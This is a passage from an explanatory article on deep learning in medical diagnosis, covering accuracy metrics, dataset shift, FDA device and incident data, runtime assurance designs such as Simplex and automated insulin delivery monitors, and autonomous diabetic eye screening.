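# Deep learning in medical diagnosis and disease prediction: failures, patient harm and runtime assurance

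## Learned components in diagnosis and how their errors harm patients

Deep learning builds software by fitting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. In medicine the examples are mostly images and patient records for which doctors already know the answer, such as mammograms with and without cancer, head scans with and without bleeding, and hourly vital signs from patients who did or did not develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The fitted network takes a new image or record and returns a number that is high when the case resembles the diseased examples. Hospitals and screening programmes use these numbers to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first, whom to call back for a biopsy and, in a few uses, whom to send home without a doctor reviewing the case.

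A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Diagnosis is a safety-critical use of learned components because a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Engineers of aircraft and other machines have a method for such components called runtime assurance, in which they check the component while it is in use and switch to a trusted fallback when a check fails. How far this method can help in a clinic depends on what errors the models make and how those errors reach patients.

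### From an image to a decision

The software receives a digital X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network multiplies small patches of the grid by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and sets any negative sum to zero. The results form a new grid, which the next layer processes in the same way with its own weights. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. The last layer produces a single number, which a final function converts to the score, a value from 0 to 1. The network processes a patient record similarly, with age, heart rate and laboratory values entered as a row of numbers and some convention for representing tests that nobody ordered.

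The network's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. For each training image, the program compares the score *s* with the known answer and computes a penalty, usually −ln(*s*) if the disease is present and −ln(1 − *s*) if it is absent. The penalty for a cancer is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, and shifts the weight in that direction. After many thousands of images, the scores separate images with the disease from those without it about as well as that network can. Nothing in the procedure restricts the network to signs of disease. If most of the cancer images came from one hospital's scanner, using visual traces of that scanner also lowers the penalty, and the finished network may respond to them.

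To turn a network's score into a decision, the developer or the hospital has to choose a threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Changing the threshold can therefore make the test more cautious or more lax without retraining the network, and choosing it is a medical judgement about which error is worse.

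A diagnostic model estimates whether a disease is present now, while a predictive model estimates whether it will appear later. Brain MRI software listed in the October edition of Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) may help forecast which patients with mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Software in the late-November *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) estimates breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from a three-dimensional mammogram. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days, but a five-year forecast takes five years to check, and the care it prompts may change the outcome in the meantime. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can distort retraining. If a sepsis model prompts early treatment and the high-risk patients survive, retraining the model on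 their records teaches it that such patients were at low risk.

### Roles in care

The harm from a wrong score depends on how a clinic uses the model. The mildest use is sorting a queue, where the software moves suspicious scans to the front and a radiologist still reads all of them. Missing a brain bleed then delays its diagnosis, though that delay may itself harm the patient. Software used as a second reader examines the same image as a human and marks what the human may have overlooked. A miss leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, provided that the human looks just as carefully. PAPNET, authorised in 1995 and one of the oldest products on the American market, rescreened cervical smears.

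A bedside alert interrupts staff when a score, recalculated as new measurements arrive, crosses a threshold. An advisory tool suggests a measurement, a marked region or a likely diagnosis to a clinician who is already considering the case. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives Paige Prostate Detect, which helps pathologists read digitised biopsy slides, as an example. A model can also decide alone. The same guide names LumineticsCore, an eye-screening product formerly called IDx-DR, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. With such a system, no clinician reads the image before the result goes out, and a false negative may stay hidden until symptoms appear or the next screening visit.

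### Authorised devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, publishes a list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The next largest specialties were cardiovascular medicine (154), neurology (76), anaesthesiology (30), gastroenterology and urology combined (27), and haematology (22). The number of decisions per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology's share of authorisations fell from a peak of 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

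These totals are a poor guide to what hospitals use. Lee and Youn point out that an authorised product is not necessarily adopted, and that a new version of an old product can be listed separately. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. Some software for clinicians does not need authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* sets out the legal test, which depends partly on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Mesko found no authorised device built on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, although clinicians use such tools.

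A device can be on the list without evidence that it benefits patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually doesn't need to run a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device on an earlier version of the list. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. For nearly all the rest, the evidence consists of accuracy figures.

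### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both depend on the threshold, and neither answers the question that a flagged patient would put to a doctor, which is how likely the disease now is. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease:

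PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease, has a larger influence than most people expect. As an example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 10,000 people in a screening programme where 1% have the disease, then on 10,000 in a specialist clinic where 30% do.

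| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Of these, missed | 10 | 300 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 990 | 700 |
| PPV | 90 of 1,080, about 8% | 2,700 of 3,400, about 79% |

Both columns use the same model. In the screening programme, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that a tenth of the healthy is a much larger group than nine-tenths of the sick. In the clinic, most alarms are correct and the concern is missed disease. About 4.5% of the people the model clears there have the disease, compared with 0.1% in screening.

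Developers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high even when a model has serious problems. If every score were halved, the AUROC would not change, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would miss many patients it used to catch.

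Halving the predicted probabilities destroys calibration, which is their agreement with observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a score of 0.8, about 80% have the disease or go on to develop it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the true rates, which a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have missed.

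### Dataset shift

Drift of this sort is one consequence of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Guan and colleagues classify dataset shift by what changes. Here, *X* stands for the inputs, such as an image or a set of laboratory values, and *Y* for the presence or absence of disease.

- In covariate shift the inputs change, so P(*X*) differs, but the same inputs still mean the same thing: P(*Y*|*X*) stays put. A model built on elderly patients goes to work on younger ones.
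- In label shift the disease becomes more or less common, so P(*Y*) changes, while sick and healthy people each look as they did before. An outbreak has this effect.
- In concept shift the relation P(*Y*|*X*) itself changes. New clinical guidelines can attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

The two columns of the table show pure label shift. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPV falls from 79% to 8% when the model moves from clinic to screening programme. A real example of concept shift came in 2016, when an international redefinition of sepsis replaced criteria based on signs of inflammation with criteria based on organ dysfunction. Fosset and colleagues report that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. They also cite research on prediction models for antipsychotic treatment in schizophrenia, where a model that did well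 at one hospital had nearly random accuracy at another.

Shift affects whole populations of cases, but a single case can also lie far from anything in the training data, for example because the image is corrupt or a laboratory value is extreme. Such an out-of-distribution input is dangerous because the network still returns a score for it, and that score may be close to 0 or 1. Gradual shift shows up, if at all, in statistics over weeks or months, whereas a single bad input needs to be checked before anyone acts on its score.

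### From a wrong output to an injury

Most wrong outputs harm no one. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes harm as developing in stages, from a weakness in the data or design to a wrong output, a human response, a changed decision and finally harm. A clinician who overrules a bad score stops this sequence. According to the paper, a correct output can also lead to harm, for instance when a hospital sets a threshold so low that referrals exceed what its specialists can see and everybody waits longer.

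False reassurance is the most direct way a diagnostic model harms patients. The model scores a diseased patient below the threshold, the patient goes home or the scan goes to the bottom of the queue, and the disease progresses without treatment. The severity of the harm depends on the disease and on whether a human independently reviews the same evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that independent review less likely. One report to the FDA describes a patient who received a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and later returned with serious chest pain.

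False alarms harm patients mainly through the follow-up they trigger. A flag may lead to further imaging, a biopsy, a referral or treatment, all of which carry risks, and patients may spend weeks anxious between steps. In the screening example, 990 healthy people face possible follow-up so that 90 sick people can be detected. That may still be worthwhile if the next step is a harmless second look, but not if it is surgery. False alarms also use up appointments that could have gone to other patients.

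Frequent false alarms also affect how staff respond. Studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin review found that clinicians accept a smaller share of alerts as the notifications repeat. A nurse who has answered eleven false alarms is understandably less likely to act on the twelfth, which can delay treatment if that patient is ill. The model's sensitivity does not reflect this harm, because the alert still counts as a correct detection.

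An error in a diagnostic model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Dan D'Orazio, who runs the consultancy Sage Growth Partners, on why some hospital leaders hesitate to adopt AI. He says people make many mistakes, but leaders feel able to control how far a human mistake spreads. Simple arithmetic supports their concern. If two doctors each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are independent, both miss the same cancer only 1% of the time. Real doctors share some blind spots, so the true figure is higher. But if a network misses 10% of cancers, every copy of that version misses the same ones when given the same images, whichever hospital runs it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a population health management algorithm that systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical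 need. The flaw was in the algorithm itself, so patients could not have avoided it by going to another hospital with the same software.

### Harm on record, and why its rate is unknown

American law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities that use medical devices to report device-related deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Several teams have searched these reports for devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. The reports comprised 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489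 events for 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. A Reuters investigation, published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025.

Little of this concerns a network misreading an image. A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter with a phone app account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues collected. Both deaths involved users of the meter, and neither report gives any sign that the device played a part. Only 115 of the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted mention software, algorithms or programming. Among the diagnostic cases, one report alleges that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures wrongly. It mentions no injury, and the manufacturer says it indicates no safety issue.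 At least 16 other reports say that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one event and that no patient was harmed.

The most serious allegations concern surgery. Acclarent's TruDi system shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. In the roughly three years before Acclarent added machine learning to it, the FDA received eight reports about the system. Since then it has received at least 100. At least ten people were injured in that later period, and two of them had strokes and are suing. Nobody has published how many operations used the system before and after the change, so it is unclear whether reports became more frequent per operation. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

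Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, since a manufacturer or regulator has accepted that a problem exists. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% among those with one, which is consistent with the view that faults are missed when evidence is thin. However, products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with a learned component.

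These numbers are not rates of harm, because the FDA's database does not record how many times clinicians used each device. The counts are also unreliable, since an error is included only if somebody notices it, connects the injury with the software and reports it. A missed tumour may be discovered a year later in another hospital, where no one knows that software once scored the scan. The reporting form was designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants. Babic and colleagues observe that the usual descriptions of a malfunction do not cover poor performance in one group of patients or after a change in the population. All 943 reports they examined lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. They also caution that a product may have many reports because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting.

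*ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a separate reporting channel that opened in August 2026. ECRI, an American non-profit organisation for patient safety, has collected confidential reports of device problems since 1972 and now explicitly asks for reports of AI errors, including those that staff caught in time. It investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and issues public hazard warnings where needed. Earlier in the year, ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* ranked AI in diagnosis first among ten patient-safety concerns for 2026. Failure to recognise and report harm ranked fifth, and a culture of blame, which discourages reporting, ranked eighth.

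Alongside the extension, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% could not say whether they had seen a wrong output. The sample is small, and the tool respondents encountered most often was software that drafts consultation notes, so the figures are weak evidence about diagnostic networks in particular.

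## Runtime assurance: checking a learned component while it is in use

Tests before release cannot cover every scan a model will process, and incident reports arrive after an error has reached a patient. Runtime assurance is meant to catch errors between those two points. A monitor checks the model while it is in use and triggers a switch to a fallback when it detects a problem. In some machines, this arrangement comes with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

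### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, for factories and defence systems that could not stop for a software upgrade. Simplex pairs a complex program that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified, and switches between them. The usual safeguard at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, which made upgrades awkward. A new version on a minority of the computers would always be outvoted, and a bug in a version on the majority would bring the whole system down.

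In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a much faster program may be too complicated to prove correct. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the fast program finishes in time and its list passes the check, the user gets that list. Otherwise, bubble sort sorts the items, so the user gets a correct result even if the fast program has errors.

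Sorting is easy to protect because checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. There is no similar check for whether a rudder movement is "correct", so Simplex tests only whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after a control command. A command that passes goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

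Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the test with a car heading for a wall. The car is in an allowed state as long as it has not hit the wall, but it is in a safe state only if it can still stop. For a speed *v*, a distance *d* and a maximum braking rate *a*, the car can stop if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the wall is 50 metres away, the highest safe speed is about 28 metres per second, or 100 km/h. At 40 metres per second, a crash is certain even though the car is still undamaged, so the monitor has to predict whether the car will be able to stop. Several times a second, it calculates where the next command would put the car. If the car could still stop from there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback brakes fully, which works because the previous check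 showed that the car could stop from its present state. Repeating this argument at every step proves that the car never hits the wall, whatever program is driving it.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft works this way. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and when that path comes too close to the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was in the position of the unverified component, and the Auto GCAS software, acting as the trusted fallback, recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

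### What the guarantee requires

The proof for the car depends on a safety condition that instruments can measure. Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe and control the machine's state. They divide the possible states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states that are neither. The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational and mishap states, like a walker's distance from the edge of a cliff. The monitor needs a measurement of that distance to compare with a limit.

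The monitor must also act while recovery is still possible. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, de Niz (2020) points out that a correct replacement command can still come too late, and proposes a protected timer that triggers the fallback if the main program misses its deadline. The monitor should not act too early either. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Repeated false alerts can similarly lead clinicians to stop responding.

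The third requirement, that the fallback be safe from every state in which it may take over and not just on average, is the hardest to meet. For example, full braking saves the car at 28 metres per second but fails at 29. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover. If they know it only roughly, they must draw a cautious boundary, and the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

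*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers do not have to prove the fallback safe in advance if checks during operation confirm that its plans are safe. The system can keep the last plan that passed and follow it if the fallback fails to produce another. This approach still requires a model of the machine accurate enough to predict whether a plan will work.

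Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the fallback. The monitor and the switch also need verification, because safety now depends on them. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough, because every extra part can fail.

### What a monitor can watch

There is no formula for a chest X-ray like the one for braking distance. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues note in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that the images and records a network receives in use come without the right answer. A monitor therefore has to measure a surrogate, something that tends to accompany errors.

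An input monitor examines the case itself. The simplest kind checks whether the case meets written operating conditions, such as a patient age range, a type of scanner and an image that covers the whole organ. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call these conditions the operational design domain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Others estimate statistically how far a case lies from the training data, which is one form of out-of-distribution detection.

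An internal-state monitor checks the values that the network's layers compute for each case. During development, engineers record the patterns that the training cases produce, and the monitor rejects a new case whose pattern falls outside them. This can reveal unusual features that are hard to define in terms of pixels. But a neuron's value has no clinical meaning, so a doctor cannot write the monitor's rule or judge whether it is sensible.

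Output monitors check the model's result. They may reject scores close to the decision threshold, organ outlines of an impossible size, or a polyp that appears in one video frame and vanishes in the next. Their main weakness is that neural networks often give wrong results with very high confidence, so a confidence check misses some of the worst errors.

Dario and colleagues cite research showing that a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on ordinary ones. They therefore distinguish monitors that look for unfamiliar data from those that try to predict the model's mistakes. This matters when a hospital tests a monitor, because a high detection rate for unusual images is weak evidence of how many misdiagnoses the monitor would stop.

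Monitors that track performance over time pool results from many cases. Ideally they compare the model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that true labels are often unavailable during use. Teams then track changes in the inputs or in the share of positive results instead. If a monitor shows a decline, the hospital can retrain the model or switch it off, but this cannot protect the patients whose cases revealed the decline, because clinicians have already acted on those results.

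Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues sketch how a hospital might combine monitors in a system that detects heart disease from electrical recordings, ultrasound images and patient histories. Any one of these sources can be faulty, so checking only the images would miss a corrupt patient history. The design is a proof of concept, without a trial to measure how many wrong diagnoses it would prevent.

### The arithmetic of abstention

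When a monitor rejects a diagnostic output, the model abstains and the case goes to the fallback, usually a doctor. The share of cases that the model keeps is its coverage. The error rate of the whole arrangement is

total error = coverage × error on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × fallback error

The fallback error here is the doctor's error rate on the deferred cases only. For example, a model working alone errs on 50 of 1,000 cases. A hospital adds a monitor that defers 20% of them, and the model's error rate on the remaining 800 is 3%.

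| | Errors on 800 accepted cases | Errors on 200 deferred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Doctor errs on 6% of deferred cases | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Doctor errs on 15% of deferred cases | 24 | 30 | 54 |

The monitor performs equally well in the last two rows. In both, it flags a fifth of the cases, and these contain more than half of the model's errors. The model would have been wrong on 13% of the flagged cases, so abstaining on them reduces total errors only if the doctor is wrong on fewer than 13%. A doctor's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to their error rate on these cases, because images that are blurred or show a rare condition are often difficult for people too.

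A good doctor cannot make up for a monitor that defers the wrong cases. If the monitor deferred 200 of 1,000 cases at random, a model with a 5% error rate would make 40 errors on the other 800. A doctor with a 6% error rate would make 12 more on the deferred cases, for a total of 52, compared with 50 without the monitor.

The formula also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. A hospital that cares more about one of them should do the calculation separately for patients with and without the disease. The hospital has to decide how many deferred cases its staff can handle. Deferring more cases usually lowers the model's error rate on the rest, but gives doctors more to read. Developers can set the cut-off for deferral using past cases. Some systems do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that ties the cut-off to a chosen error rate.

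### Automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes. It is among the clinical systems closest to the engineering model, because a sensor measures the relevant state and doctors agree on a target range of 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dl).

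An insulin overdose can kill within hours. Insulin cannot be removed from the body once it is delivered, and a dose may take up to six hours to have its full effect. A patient with a normal glucose reading can therefore already be heading for dangerously low glucose.

As a simple safeguard, many insulin pumps suspend delivery when glucose is low. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to simulated patients. The rule acts only after glucose has fallen below 70 mg/dl, when it blocks any dose of insulin and makes the patient eat a rescue meal, for example 15 grams.

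Other monitors judge the dose in context. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes one that cuts the dose to zero if the controller is giving too much and substitutes a fixed maximum if the controller is giving too little. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) combined medical rules with machine learning to forecast glucose and choose the corrective dose. They reported no missed hazards and few false alarms on two simulated test systems and two sets of real patient data. However, part of that safeguard is itself learned, so somebody has to verify it as well.

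*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) followed Simplex more closely. This experimental phone app lets a neural network predict meals and give insulin early. A simple controller calculates its own dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin still active in the body. The design relies on the observation that all correct dosing algorithms deliver about the same amount of insulin in the long run and differ mainly in timing, so GlucOS limits how much more insulin the network can have given than the simple controller would have.

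Every five minutes, both models propose a delivery rate, and the app adds up the differences between their rates over the past three hours. The pump receives the network's rate as long as this total stays within an allowance, which is three hours' worth of the background insulin that the person needs even without food. Once the total reaches the allowance, the app clamps the network's rate to the nearest permitted value. Someone who needs one unit an hour could receive at most three units early. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose that the body produces should use up the surplus over the next three hours.

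A second monitor compares the actual change in glucose with the change that the app's calculations predict. It covers situations in which both models are wrong together, such as exercise, which makes the body need less insulin. The response has three levels:

- If glucose falls faster than predicted by less than 30 mg/dl an hour, the app raises the target glucose level by up to 10 mg/dl.
- If the gap reaches 30 mg/dl, the app stops insulin delivery until the gap narrows.
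- If the gap stays that large for more than two hours, the app alerts the user, who then has to dose by hand.

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the dose limit on 21 virtual patients in a simulator. They multiplied the network's doses by ten to imitate a malicious or badly broken model. Without the limit, the patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dl, which would probably have killed real people. With the limit, they spent an average of 78.22% of their time in the target range. The recommended minimum is 70%, and correct dosing achieved 88.44%. The average does not show how much of the remaining time was spent at low glucose, which becomes dangerous faster than high glucose.

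The limit also restricts a network that is working properly. The table shows the share of time in the target range for that case.

| Virtual patients | Simple controller alone | Network alone | Network with dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The limit removed about an eighth of the network's advantage over the simple controller for adults and children, and nearly all of it for adolescents.

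In the published evaluation, only one person used the full system to control his insulin. His time in range was 97.2% in the first week he relied on the network, compared with 96.3% before. One week in a patient whose glucose was already well controlled is very weak evidence of a benefit. It is better evidence of how often the fallback acts. The pump followed the simple controller's command 27.1% of the time and the network's 39.9%, and the two agreed the rest of the time.

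Over a later 90-day period, the monitor of his glucose response found a gap of 30 mg/dl or more 9.0% of the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the app never handed dosing back to him. The researchers reviewed the latest week with him and found that exercise explained all five episodes that lasted at least half an hour. The monitor had detected real changes in his body, so these episodes were not simply false alarms.

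The researchers also used mathematical proof to check the app's critical code and found nine bugs. All were outside the core dosing algorithms, in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, which interacted with the algorithms in unexpected ways.

Two small trials have tested neural networks that control insulin pumps in people. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reviews a pilot study in which patients' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with a network and 87.5% with an established algorithm. The other trial gave six adults a network that reproduces an existing dosing algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that no dose differed when glucose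 was below 70 mg/dl. A network that copies a known algorithm is easier to monitor, because engineers can calculate what each dose should have been.

### How diagnosis differs from controlling a machine

A glucose sensor provides a new reading every five minutes, whatever the network predicted. In diagnosis, the network estimates whether the patient has the disease, and an instrument that could measure this quickly and independently would make the network unnecessary. Dario and colleagues make a similar point about computer vision in general, which has no straightforward alternative to neural networks for checking their results. A diagnostic monitor can therefore only estimate the risk of an error. The correct diagnosis may come from a biopsy days later or from a tumour that appears years later. Many patients whom the model clears never get a confirmed diagnosis, because nobody has a reason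 to test them further.

Diagnosis also has no safe fallback comparable to braking. Flagging every doubtful case sends healthy people for biopsies, while clearing them all leaves disease untreated. Withholding the result makes the patient wait, which is harmful if the scan shows a brain haemorrhage. Insulin delivery has a milder form of this problem. Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping insulin can be dangerous for someone with high glucose and too little active insulin, but they could limit the size of a wrong dose and correct it at the next reading. A clinic that wrongly sends a patient home can limit the harm only by having someone check the case again.

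In medical diagnosis, the roles of people and software are usually reversed as well. In one of Sha's examples, the component that nobody can verify is a surgical patient who presses a button for more painkiller, and the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. The F-16's software also guards against a human. In a clinic, however, a doctor has to catch the software's errors, and no doctor is correct on every case that a monitor might defer. A radiologist who has already seen the network's score may also be swayed by it, which breaks Sha's rule that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the fallback. At night, there may be no radiologist free to take over in time.

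Without a fallback that is always safe, a hospital has to rely on measured error rates instead of a proof of safety. The abstention formula shows which error rates it needs. The doctors' error rate on deferred cases is probably the hardest to obtain, because measuring it requires confirmed diagnoses for the patients whose cases were hardest to judge.

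## Diabetic eye screening: refusing images that cannot be read

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, bleed and leak, and in the late (proliferative) stage fragile new ones grow. Fluid may also collect in the macula, the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. Diabetic retinopathy is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, so guidelines call for regular eye examinations.

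In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic system, to detect retinopathy from photographs taken in a primary care office. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes an FDA official as saying that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Primary care staff can photograph a retina, but the doctors there may not feel able to judge the picture. If a specialist had to review every photograph, the software would do little to relieve the shortage of specialists.

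Errors are also less dangerous here than in many other diagnoses. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, so nobody receives treatment because of the software's output alone. A patient the software wrongly clears is due for another photograph in a year. Ophthalmologists also miss many cases. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's results, which is unusual.

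### The visit, step by step

An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, a quality algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right area and whether their focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the software indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. In the trial that led to authorisation, after three failed attempts, operators gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. If those attempts failed, the software returned "insufficient quality" and no diagnosis.

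Photographs that pass go to the diagnostic algorithm, which has separate detectors for visible signs of retinopathy, such as haemorrhages, fatty deposits called exudates, and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels. Most of these detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small pieces of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient, which is positive if either eye appears to have macular oedema or more than mild retinopathy. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the doctor receives either an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional or a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months.

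The quality check is an input monitor, and it works under unusually good conditions because the patient is still at the camera when the software rejects an image, so the operator can take another. The patient needs the fallback, an eye examination that usually means a separate appointment elsewhere, only if retaking the image fails.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites in 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned them with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. A specialist reading centre graded these images without seeing the software's results. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but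 an outside company kept the software locked so that nobody could change it.

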